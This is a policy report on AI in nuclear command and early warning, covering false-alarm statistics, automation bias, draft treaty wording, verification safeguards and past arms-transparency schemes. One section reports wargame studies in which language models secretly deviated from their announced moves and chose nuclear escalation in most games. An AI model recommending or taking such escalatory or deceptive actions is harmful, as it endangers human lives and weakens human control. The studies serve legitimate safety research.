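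Such a rate would be hard to demonstrate. If software handles *n* harmless events without a false alarm, a tester can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate of 1 in a million therefore takes about 3 million events without a false alarm, or 3,000 years at 1,000 events a year. Testers can simulate events instead, but they have no data from a real nuclear attack to check the simulations against.

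The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack. Suppose the chance is 1 in 100 on one day in a severe crisis. About 2.7 ambiguous events occur on an average day, which gives 0.00027 expected false alarms against 0.01 true ones, so an alarm that day would be about 97% likely to be real. The same output should be read in nearly opposite ways in the two cases, and the difference comes entirely from a political judgement about the chance of attack, which sensors cannot measure. That judgement can be wrong. Soviet leaders in 1983 feared an attack much more than they had reason to, and a leader with such a fear will believe a false alarm.

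A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. If a separate radar wrongly confirms only 1 in 100 false alarms and never misses an attack, false alarms fall to 0.001 a year, and a confirmed alarm is as likely to be real as false. But if one model reads both the satellite and radar data, an error in that model can affect both readings, and the benefit may disappear.

### What AI could add to early warning

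Better classifiers would still help. In the example, cutting the error rate tenfold would reduce false alarms from one a decade to one a century, so officers would less often have to recognize an alarm as false. Better software could also miss fewer real attacks, which would make a surprise first strike less attractive. In their 2025 version, Schwartz and Horowitz write that quicker and more accurate detection could give leaders more time to consider a response, because computers can process far more data than people can under pressure. They later noted that the gain is smaller when the adversary has a small arsenal, since there is less data to process.

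Shanahan also lists early warning among the uses of AI that could make nuclear war less likely, along with monitoring arms control agreements and keeping warheads safe. These expectations are reasonable, but they rest mostly on arguments about what AI could do. There is much less public evidence about how it performs in a nuclear warning system.

For faster analysis to help, the people deciding also have to get the time it saves. If AI shortens the analysis of a warning by five minutes, a government can spend those minutes checking the warning, or it can expect a decision five minutes sooner. An adversary that adopts similar tools may push it towards the faster decision.

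### Whether people would catch the error

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's advice too much and to stop looking for contrary evidence. If this bias is strong, keeping a person in the chain offers less protection than it appears to.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid missed events when it failed to flag them. Some also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which were fully reliable, contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at monitoring.

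Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to military work, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Training may therefore help, though a short course could lead to more over-reliance than no training.

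Neither experiment involved trained warning crews, who practise on their equipment and know that it fails. Petrov distrusted the satellite system partly because it was new, and the American crews of 1979 and 1980 checked their screens against other sources. Crews might scrutinise software less if it had been right for twenty years, even though the base-rate example suggests that its first alarm would probably still be false.

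Lin describes how a human could remain formally in control but have little to contribute. An automated chain could begin with satellite and radar data and end with a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader would make the decision, but everything they knew about the attack would come from the system making the recommendation. This is probably the best argument for protecting functions other than the launch decision, and it holds even if automation bias is not especially strong.

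### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the recent attention has gone to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

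News of the study centred on the figure of 95%, which was reported for two different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that both sides signalled in 95% of games, for example by announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne also reports that in 95% of games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a strike on a limited military target. Both figures are 20 games out of 21. The game without a tactical strike was the one GPT-5.2 played against itself.

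So the 95% is a share of games. It is not a share of decisions, and one strike by one side at any point in a game was enough to count. The results for each model were lower:

| Model | Used a tactical weapon | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

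Even the last column needs careful reading, because Payne's rules included random accidents that turned some nuclear-level moves into more extreme ones. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower option it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only once somebody had used a tactical weapon. In one scenario Payne told the models that success "requires decisive nuclear action". It's not very surprising, then, that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, since a concession would usually have lost territory.

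The rules don't fully explain the results, because the models behaved quite differently under them. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used a tactical weapon only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used one every time and won 75% of the games. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not account for the whole change. A model that looks cautious in one test may therefore not be cautious in another.

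Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test in 2026. Their models answered single multiple-choice questions and did not play against an opponent, so it is not a replication. Eight models advised a state in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the state and the wording and running each prompt five times produced about 380,000 answers.

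The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of escalation answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from what each study counted. A 16-turn game, about the average length of Payne's games, contains 32 decisions, one for each side per turn. If each decision independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in the game would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. The scoring, the pressure in the scenarios and the presence of an opponent could plausibly account for much of the rest.

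The more useful finding for a drafter is that the answers were unstable. All five runs of a prompt agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though the gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

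Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results cannot show that the models are more dangerous advisers than people. They cite one comparison, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could respond more aggressively than national security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear options. But people also use nuclear weapons in war games. Schwartz and Horowitz describe games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

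These experiments are evidence about language models that recommend what to do in a crisis. They have little bearing on software that classifies radar signals or predicts when a missile part will wear out.

### Automated retaliation and automated threats

The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once somebody activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person remained in the chain. Some form of the system may still be active.

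Perimeter followed fixed rules and needed no machine learning, so a commitment that mentions only AI would not cover it. It also had a serious purpose, since an enemy that expects retaliation even after killing the leadership has less reason to strike first, and leaders who trust the system have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a similar case in 2019 for an American system based on AI. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that an attack might destroy the command network before the president could give an order. Any state that fears losing its leadership faces this problem, but automation is only one answer. Several American presidents delegated launch authority to others in certain circumstances, and a state can also make its forces and communications harder to destroy. Neither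 option depends on a computer correctly recognising a nuclear attack with no earlier example to draw on.

Such a system could also be used more aggressively. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a machine might make the threat more believable, just as a driver might win a game of chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

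Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with preregistered survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. Some respondents read that the decision would stay with Vladimir Putin, and others read that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically. British and American intelligence confirmed the order in both versions.

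The first study surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human decision. They also put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, against 10.9% of the other group. A second study, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and dropped the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

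In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order. They were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Yet they did not find the automated threat more believable, and put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases. They also did not think an accident was significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have found backing down from it easier to justify to voters.

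The effect on MPs is puzzling, and it comes from a small sample and one hypothetical crisis. Respondents were also assured that the system was switched on, which a real government would rarely be. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest" and point out that a state could bluff about having such a system.

Even so, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that a state would gain little by being the only one to automate its launches. A government planning to seize territory might see some advantage in it. The experiment does not measure whether fear of losing control would outweigh that advantage, though for most leaders it probably would.

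### The functions the evidence covers

Put against the five functions, the evidence supports limits of quite different widths.

| Function | A use that is fairly easy to defend | Limit that the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force management | predicting when a missile part will fail | none specific to AI |
| Planning | working out a cruise missile's route in peacetime | no reliance on language models for options in a crisis |
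| Situation monitoring | an extra check on radar and satellite data | no AI as the only source of warning |
| Decision-making | searching and sorting documents | no AI recommendation to use nuclear weapons |
| Force direction | guarding against unauthorised access | no AI authorising or triggering a launch |

The case for the last limit rests less on experiments than on the stakes. Nobody has tested an AI launch system against real attacks, and nobody could do so safely. Combined with the base-rate problem, that is a good enough reason to exclude it. The evidence on decision-making is more direct but applies to particular language models, which developers replace within months. A better model might give more consistent answers, though consistency alone would not make them good ones. (Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation in Jensen and colleagues' test and also the one that most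 often chose nuclear use.)

A complete ban on AI in situation monitoring would be hard to justify, since it would also rule out software that reduces false alarms. The evidence favours keeping a separate way for people to see the original sensor data, and training them to use it. There is almost no case for excluding AI from force management. Lin regards uses as lower in risk when people have time to review the output, can measure success clearly and can isolate a failure, and most maintenance forecasting meets these conditions.

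Some of the risk lies outside nuclear command. Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems could shape what leaders believe in a crisis without their knowing that AI was involved, and recommends that US officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Lin gives two further examples, neither of which would breach a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command. AI that helped an adversary find missile submarines could make a first strike more tempting, and an AI with authority to attack satellites in a conventional war might hit ones that also serve nuclear forces.

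## Wording the nuclear exclusion and checking that it is kept

Governments that have made pledges about AI and nuclear weapons have promised to keep humans in control, but none has promised to keep AI out of any particular function. Under these pledges, software can still read the radar, judge whether an attack is under way and draft the advice, provided that a person gives the order. The Hindu piece proposes more than that, so a drafter working from it has to choose which functions to bar AI from, with no official text to copy.

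### Seven functions and three scopes

The five functions of US doctrine are too broad to define the exclusion. "Situation monitoring", for example, includes both the radar that detects an object and the judgement that the object is a hostile missile. The term "NC3" is ambiguous. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in China it refers mainly to the software used in technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for all five functions. Chinese and American diplomats could agree to keep AI out of "NC3" and mean different things, so it is safer to list the specific functions the exclusion covers.

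The table divides nuclear command into seven functions and shows which of them an exclusion would cover under three possible scopes. A launch-only exclusion keeps AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A launch-and-advice exclusion also keeps it out of whatever directly informs that decision. A whole-system exclusion keeps it out of all seven functions.

| Function | What AI might do there | Launch only | Launch and advice | Whole system |
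| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | clean up a radar signal | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Data fusion | merge radar and satellite tracks | allowed | unclear | forbidden |
| Threat assessment | judge whether the tracks show an attack | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Option planning | propose targets or responses | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Authorisation | approve the use of a weapon | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
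| Sending the order | route it to the crews, or fire | unclear | unclear | forbidden |
| Cyber defence | spot intruders on the network | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

As far as outsiders know, a launch-only exclusion would forbid nothing that states do today. Even the Soviet Perimeter system left the final step to an officer. But a leader could order a machine in advance to fire if certain sensors are triggered, and the government could say that a human made the decision months earlier and the machine only carried it out. A launch-only clause therefore has to require a human decision and specify when it must be made.

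An exclusion covering both launch and advice would interfere with US Strategic Command's plan to speed up decision-making with AI. Ordinary intelligence is a bigger problem, because AI-assisted analysis of the kind reportedly used in the 2026 strikes on Iran can also reach the people who would decide on nuclear use. On a strict reading, a president who read one AI-assisted summary of a rival's troop movements and later made a nuclear decision would breach the exclusion. To avoid this, drafters would need to limit the exclusion to AI that "directly" informs a nuclear decision, and define "directly".

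This scope would also burden some states more than others. A state that plans to launch before enemy warheads land, as the United States has the option to do, must judge a warning within minutes, while a state that plans to retaliate only after an attack can wait. Short distances between rivals also reduce the time available. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that in May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. A government in that position has a strong reason to want faster software and will be reluctant to give up AI in threat assessment unless its neighbour also gives up something.

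Excluding AI from the whole nuclear command system would forbid routine software. In a December 2024 interview, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that his forces were introducing AI to automate some routine operations. Commercial security software also commonly uses machine learning to spot unusual network traffic. Removing that software could make nuclear command easier to hack, which would defeat the purpose of the exclusion.

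### What governments have pledged

The most widely reused wording dates from 2022, when France, the United Kingdom and the United States told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In its nuclear posture review that year, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for much the same actions. The promise covered decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

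"Informing" extends this wording beyond the launch decision, and "executing" covers the sending of orders. But the states that use the phrase have never fully explained which actions are critical, so a government could reasonably claim that its warning software is helpful but not critical.

The United States put the same commitment into the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023. The version it published that November, after seeking other states' support, does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states had objected behind closed doors. A rule that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons might seem to accept that humans may decide to use them. The 2024 Seoul summit text addressed this concern by repeating the 2022 wording and adding that it was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of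 nuclear weapons. Pakistan endorsed that text. Nuclear states give up very little by accepting such a phrase, and a clause meant for wide support should probably include one.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers only the decision to launch, not warning, planning or the sending of orders. It is still the most valuable of the pledges in one respect, because two rivals agreed on the same words.

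A month later the US Congress put a version into its annual defence act, which makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Because this is only a statement of policy, it doesn't ban any particular system or set a penalty. The American commitment survived the change of government in January 2025. That October, the Trump administration joined in reiterating the 2022 wording, including the word "informing", in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers.

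### Why nuclear-armed states did not support Resolution 80/23

That statement accompanied a vote against a resolution that seems to ask for the same thing. Mexico proposed the text, which the First Committee approved by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*). When the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025, nine states voted against: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). China, India and Pakistan abstained.

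The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands", in its first operative paragraph, human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The second urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to inform relevant forums voluntarily about how they apply those policies. The resolution therefore covers every function in the table but does not exclude AI from any of them. It also accepts that states will integrate AI into these systems.

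France, Britain and the United States said that the nuclear resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. This has some basis, since the preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as help with verification, and none for warning or communications. The United States may also have objected to the forum. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation explained its vote against a companion resolution on military AI by warning of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Russia also opposed the companion resolution, and its delegate called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks of AI (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). Russia probably had similar reasons for opposing the nuclear resolution.

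Bjertén and Varella, who write for a disarmament campaign, think the votes of the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signal "grave danger". That seems too strong for the three Western powers, which restated a fairly demanding pledge when they voted no. The worry is more reasonable for North Korea and Israel.

India's own explanation of its abstention is the most useful to a drafter. After the committee vote, India (2025) said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". It added that AI in nuclear command needs more deliberation because states lack a common understanding of some concepts, that AI could improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. It did not mention unequal obligations for states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a South Asia Monitor commentary gave as the reason for the abstention. If India's stated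 reasons are the real ones, the wording matters more than who writes it. A launch-only clause with defined terms and a sentence on benefits would meet all its stated objections, while a whole-system exclusion would meet none, even if India had helped to draft it.

### The statements of 2026

India has since repeated the principle twice. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri used almost the same words at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026. On 19 October, Manish Tewari, a member of Parliament speaking for India in the First Committee, said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times reported. The change from "would" to "should" is small and may be accidental, but it turns a statement of what India itself will do into a rule for everyone, which India would need if it wanted to lead on this measure. Tewari also said that India was ready to turn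 its policy of no first use of nuclear weapons into a multilateral legal arrangement.

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

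Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 understanding because it applies to conventional operations, but it is weaker in two ways. It does not name nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would surely count as a major operation. "Involved" is also a lower standard than "control", since an officer who presses a button when prompted by a computer is involved but may not be in control. A drafter looking for agreed US–Chinese language should use the 2024 sentence and treat the 2026 one as a sign that the current American government still accepts the general idea.

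On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control over those weapons. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) quotes their warning about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". The same declaration called it "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, so the call won't bind or directly influence any of them. But it suggests that the objection from 2023 has weakened, or that the right framing can meet it, because the governments most opposed to nuclear weapons still asked for human control over them.

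The pledges cover different steps in the chain:

| Pledge | Informing the decision | Deciding | Carrying it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, UK and US, 2022 | if "critical" | yes | if "critical" |
| Political Declaration, final version, 2023 | no | no | no |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | no | yes | no |
| US defence act, 2024 | no | implied | yes |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | yes | yes | yes |
| India, October 2026 | no | yes | no |
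| Bessent's account, November 2026 | no | human "involved" | human "involved" |
| Ban-treaty parties, December 2026 | yes | yes | yes |

### Attacks from outside, and the meaning of control

All of these pledges concern AI inside a state's own nuclear command, but AI in an enemy's conventional weapons could also blind or disable that command. In *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, September 2026), Sisson and Jiang, writing from an American and a Chinese perspective, propose that the United States and China rule out autonomous attacks on each other's nuclear command and agree on what human control means.

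The first step deals with a real danger, but it covers only "autonomous" attacks, which leaves out many others. Su and colleagues describe two recent cases. Ukraine used large numbers of AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025, and some of them damaged Russian early-warning radars. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. In both cases people presumably chose the targets and AI helped the weapons reach them. A ban on autonomous attacks would have allowed both, although damage to a warning radar is just as alarming when a person chose the target.

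A ban on all attacks against nuclear command would avoid this problem. It would also be easier to check, since the victim can see that an attack happened without proving that software chose the target. But it would be harder to agree on, because some satellites and radars also serve conventional forces, and a state at war won't want to leave them alone. Cyber operations would be harder still to cover, because an intruder who is only spying on a network can look the same as one preparing to shut it down. The two governments might start with a short list of satellites that do little except watch for missile launches. India and Pakistan already exchange lists each January of nuclear installations they have promised not to attack, though these are sites such as reactors, whose locations are mostly public.

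Negotiators defining control can draw on some material from the talks on autonomous weapons. Experts there distinguish a human "in the loop", where the system waits for a person to act, from a human "on the loop", where it proceeds unless a person stops it. A 2024 UN report on those talks lists what states think an operator needs, including enough information and the ability to exercise judgement, interrupt the system or switch it off.

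These ideas only partly carry over to nuclear weapons. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so the power to interrupt has to exist before launch. "On the loop" is also unacceptable, because a launch would go ahead if a broken phone line stopped the person from objecting. A workable shared meaning for nuclear use might have three conditions: the person has seen evidence that did not come from an AI system, has the authority and time to refuse, and can prevent the launch by refusing or doing nothing. The time requirement is the weakest, because a president with six minutes to decide may have full formal power to refuse but very little ability to use it.

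### A sample clause

This draft aims somewhere between a launch-only exclusion and one for launch and advice. It is written for several states to endorse together.

> Pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and recognising that AI may help to make warning systems more reliable:
>
> 1. We will not use an AI system to decide on the use of nuclear weapons, or to issue, alter or carry out an order to use them.
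> 2. For each use of nuclear weapons, a person with lawful authority will take or confirm the decision after the events that prompt it.
> 3. We will not use an AI system to recommend the use of nuclear weapons.
> 4. We will not warn our leaders of a nuclear attack on the basis of an AI system's output alone.
> 5. Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply to every automatic system, whether or not it uses AI.

The opening words address two objections, one from non-nuclear states and the other from India and the Western powers. Paragraph 2 closes the gap for orders given to a machine in advance. The words "or confirm" cover cases such as the British prime minister's "letters of last resort", handwritten instructions to submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government. The prime minister writes them beforehand, but a commander has to establish what has happened and act on them. Paragraph 5 is needed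 because a Perimeter-like machine that fired without an officer might contain no AI. Paragraphs 3 and 4 would need a definition of "AI system", such as software whose behaviour its developers set mainly by training it on data.

A classifier might label images from an early-warning satellite as "attack" or "no attack". In the simplest arrangement, an officer sees the label next to the original image, and the command warns the national leader only if a ground radar running conventional software also shows missiles. This arrangement satisfies all five paragraphs of the clause. A launch-only exclusion would also allow it, but a whole-system exclusion would forbid it, even if the classifier reduced false alarms.

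If the classifier instead hides every event it considers harmless, the officer never sees those events, and paragraph 4 doesn't apply because the software has raised no warning. The software has still made part of the decision, since a hidden event might be a real attack. Radars have always filtered out some noise, and officers can't look at all of it, but they could look at every event that resembles a launch. With the 1,000 ambiguous events a year assumed in the earlier example, that is about three a day.

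A different flaw appears if the radar also uses AI. Paragraph 4, read literally, may still allow a warning that both systems support, because the warning rests on more than one AI system's output. Suppose one company built both systems and trained them on the same simulated launches. In the earlier example, half of confirmed alarms were false when the radar was fully independent. If the shared training instead makes the radar repeat 1 in 10 of the satellite system's false alarms, and it wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of the rest, it confirms 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 of those false alarms. That leaves 0.0109 false alarms a year against 0.001 true ones. About 92% of confirmed alarms are then false, so a fairly small overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of the second check.

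Finally, the classifier's output might automatically raise the readiness of bombers or missile crews. No paragraph forbids this, because raising readiness isn't using a weapon. But a rival could see the change by satellite and might raise its own readiness in response.

These cases suggest replacing paragraph 4:

> 4. Before warning our leaders of a nuclear attack, or dismissing an event that resembles one, our officers will consult at least one source of data that no AI system has processed. No AI system will change the readiness of our nuclear forces.

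The new version is more demanding because it obliges a state to keep at least one chain of sensors free of machine learning for as long as the promise lasts, even when newer equipment would be more accurate. At present this is probably a small burden, because nuclear states do not seem to have built AI deeply into their warning systems, but it will grow each time one of them replaces a radar. This is a reason to agree on the measure soon, and it partly answers Karnad's 2023 complaint that such a pledge was premature.

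States are least likely to accept paragraph 3. It conflicts with what US Strategic Command seems to want from AI, at least if the "options" are ranked, because a ranked list is in practice a recommendation. A drafter could let states endorse each paragraph separately, so that a state that rejected this one could still accept the others.

### What outsiders could check

Satellites made much of nuclear arms control possible because silos, submarines and bombers are large and few, and states cannot build them overnight. Satellites cannot photograph software, which is also easy to copy, and the same computer in the same bunker can run a classifier one day and not the next. Even inspectors who read every line of a rival's code would learn only what was on the machine that day. No government would let them try, since a tour of its nuclear command would show a rival where to attack it. An enemy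 is also unlikely to capture a working nuclear command system, as it might a drone.

States have made unverifiable promises about nuclear software before. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, and the United States and China made a similar agreement in 1998. Crews could have restored the old targets in minutes, so the agreements restrained little and were easy to make.

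*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, 2026) aims to turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The available safeguards mostly involve the hardware and routines around the software, which outsiders can examine more easily than the code.

**Physical separation** means the equipment that issues launch orders has no connection to any computer running AI. A visitor could follow the cables, or a state could demonstrate the layout on a mock-up without revealing a real site. This would be decent evidence for paragraph 1, because software with no path to the launch equipment can't send it an order. The evidence would cover only the equipment shown, on that day, and not the advice people receive before they give the order.

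A **one-way data link**, also called a data diode, lets information travel in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so nothing can come back. If a state puts one between its sensors and its AI system, the AI can analyse warning data but cannot alter the original records through that link. Officers can then compare the AI's conclusion with untouched data, as the revised paragraph 4 requires. An expert can test the device itself in an afternoon, but can't establish whether a second, ordinary cable runs elsewhere or whether the officers ever look at the original data.

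Under the two-person rule in an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. If the circuit really needs both switches, this shows that a launch requires human action. It is much weaker evidence of human judgement, because the crew's job is to confirm that an order is authentic and then obey it. The procedure is the same whether the person who originated the order had time to think or repeated what a screen recommended.

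Declarations are the easiest option, and Resolution 80/23 already calls for them. A bare statement proves little, but a government can publish the regulation that binds its officers, with its date and the office responsible. If the government later wants to break the rule, it has to change the regulation or ask officers to disobey it, and some of them may object or leak. It could also give its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of its launch software, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing about the software. If the state later shows the file to inspectors, perhaps after an accident, they can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the registered version, though not that this version was the one running.

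In a joint failure study, experts from rival states would work through how a warning system with AI could go wrong, using real or invented false alarms. The United States carried out a fail-safe review of its own nuclear systems in 2022, and Su and colleagues suggest that future national reviews should include failures of AI models. They also suggest that states that already cooperate could develop common methods for assessing AI risks, much as nuclear powers have worked together on stockpile safety. Rival states have also cooperated in operations. Over the turn of the year 2000, Russian and American officers in Colorado watched shared missile-warning data together in case the date change caused false alarms. Although a joint study proves nothing about compliance, it can show each side that the other's officers understand the danger. It would also force both sides to say what they mean by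 human control in a specific case, which would help with Sisson and Jiang's second step.

This modest evidence is probably enough for paragraphs 1 and 2, since most leaders would keep that promise for their own sake. The revised paragraph 4 falls in between, because the hardware can be partly checked but the officers' habits cannot.

Paragraph 3 is almost impossible to check, because none of these measures could show that a planner in an office hasn't asked a language model which targets to hit. If a government wants rivals to believe this part of its pledge, its best option is probably to publish the order that forbids its staff to use AI this way, and to require them to record the source of every nuclear option they put forward. That would at least leave documents that a later government, a parliamentary committee or a whistleblower could compare with the pledge.

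## What earlier voluntary reporting schemes delivered

States have exchanged information about their armed forces under voluntary schemes for more than forty years, and five of these schemes are the closest precedents for sharing data on military AI. The United Nations runs two of them, which collect yearly reports on arms transfers and on military spending. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention file returns on their laboratories and vaccine plants. Subscribers to the Hague Code of Conduct announce missile launches in advance. Under the Vienna Document, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) tell each other about their troops and exercises. Reporting under all five schemes is a political commitment or a standing request, not a legal duty.

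| Scheme | Begun | Members | Reported in latest year | Share | Latest year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN military spending reports | 1981 | 193 | 66 | 34% | 2025 |
| Biological Weapons Convention returns | 1987 | 189 (187 in 2024) | 113 | 60% | 2024 |
| Vienna Document | 1990 | 57 | 50 | 88% | early 2023 |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | 1991 | 193 | 75 | 39% | 2025 |
| Hague Code of Conduct | 2002 | 144 (2020) | no public count | unknown | n/a |

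On its own, the share of states that reported is a poor guide to what a scheme delivered. The Vienna Document has the highest share, but the seven states that did not report included Russia, whose army had invaded Ukraine the year before.

### Arms transfers and military budgets

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, months after the Gulf War drew attention to how many weapons Iraq had imported. Each spring, governments tell the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, how many tanks, armoured vehicles, large guns, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships and missiles they exported and imported the year before. They can also report small arms, the weapons they already hold and those they bought from their own factories. The office puts everything in a public database.

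Participation in the UN Register of Conventional Arms peaked at 124 states in 2001 and fell below 50 for 2016 and 2017, according to *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman, 2019). By the end of August 2022 only 40 states had reported on 2021, which prompted UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022). That alarm was somewhat premature, because late reports raise every year's total. The ATT Secretariat, which serves the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, later counted 65 reports for 2021. UNODA (2026) gives 71 reports for 2024 and 75 for 2025, or about 60% of the peak.

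UNODA estimates that the UN Register of Conventional Arms captures around 90% of the volume of the arms trade, because the big exporters nearly always report. Nine of the ten largest exporters reported for 2017, but only three of the ten largest importers did, including India and China. Only one state in Africa and one in the Middle East reported that year, so the Register received the least information from the regions where unexplained arms purchases cause the most worry.

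Buyers and sellers both report the same deliveries to the Register, so anyone can compare their accounts. Wezeman compared them for 2017 and found that, where both governments had reported, only 20 of 81 entries matched. Most of the causes look innocent. Governments count a delivery on different dates or put it in different categories, and the United States leaves out leased weapons that the recipients often include. But with three-quarters of the entries mismatched, a deliberately false one would not stand out.

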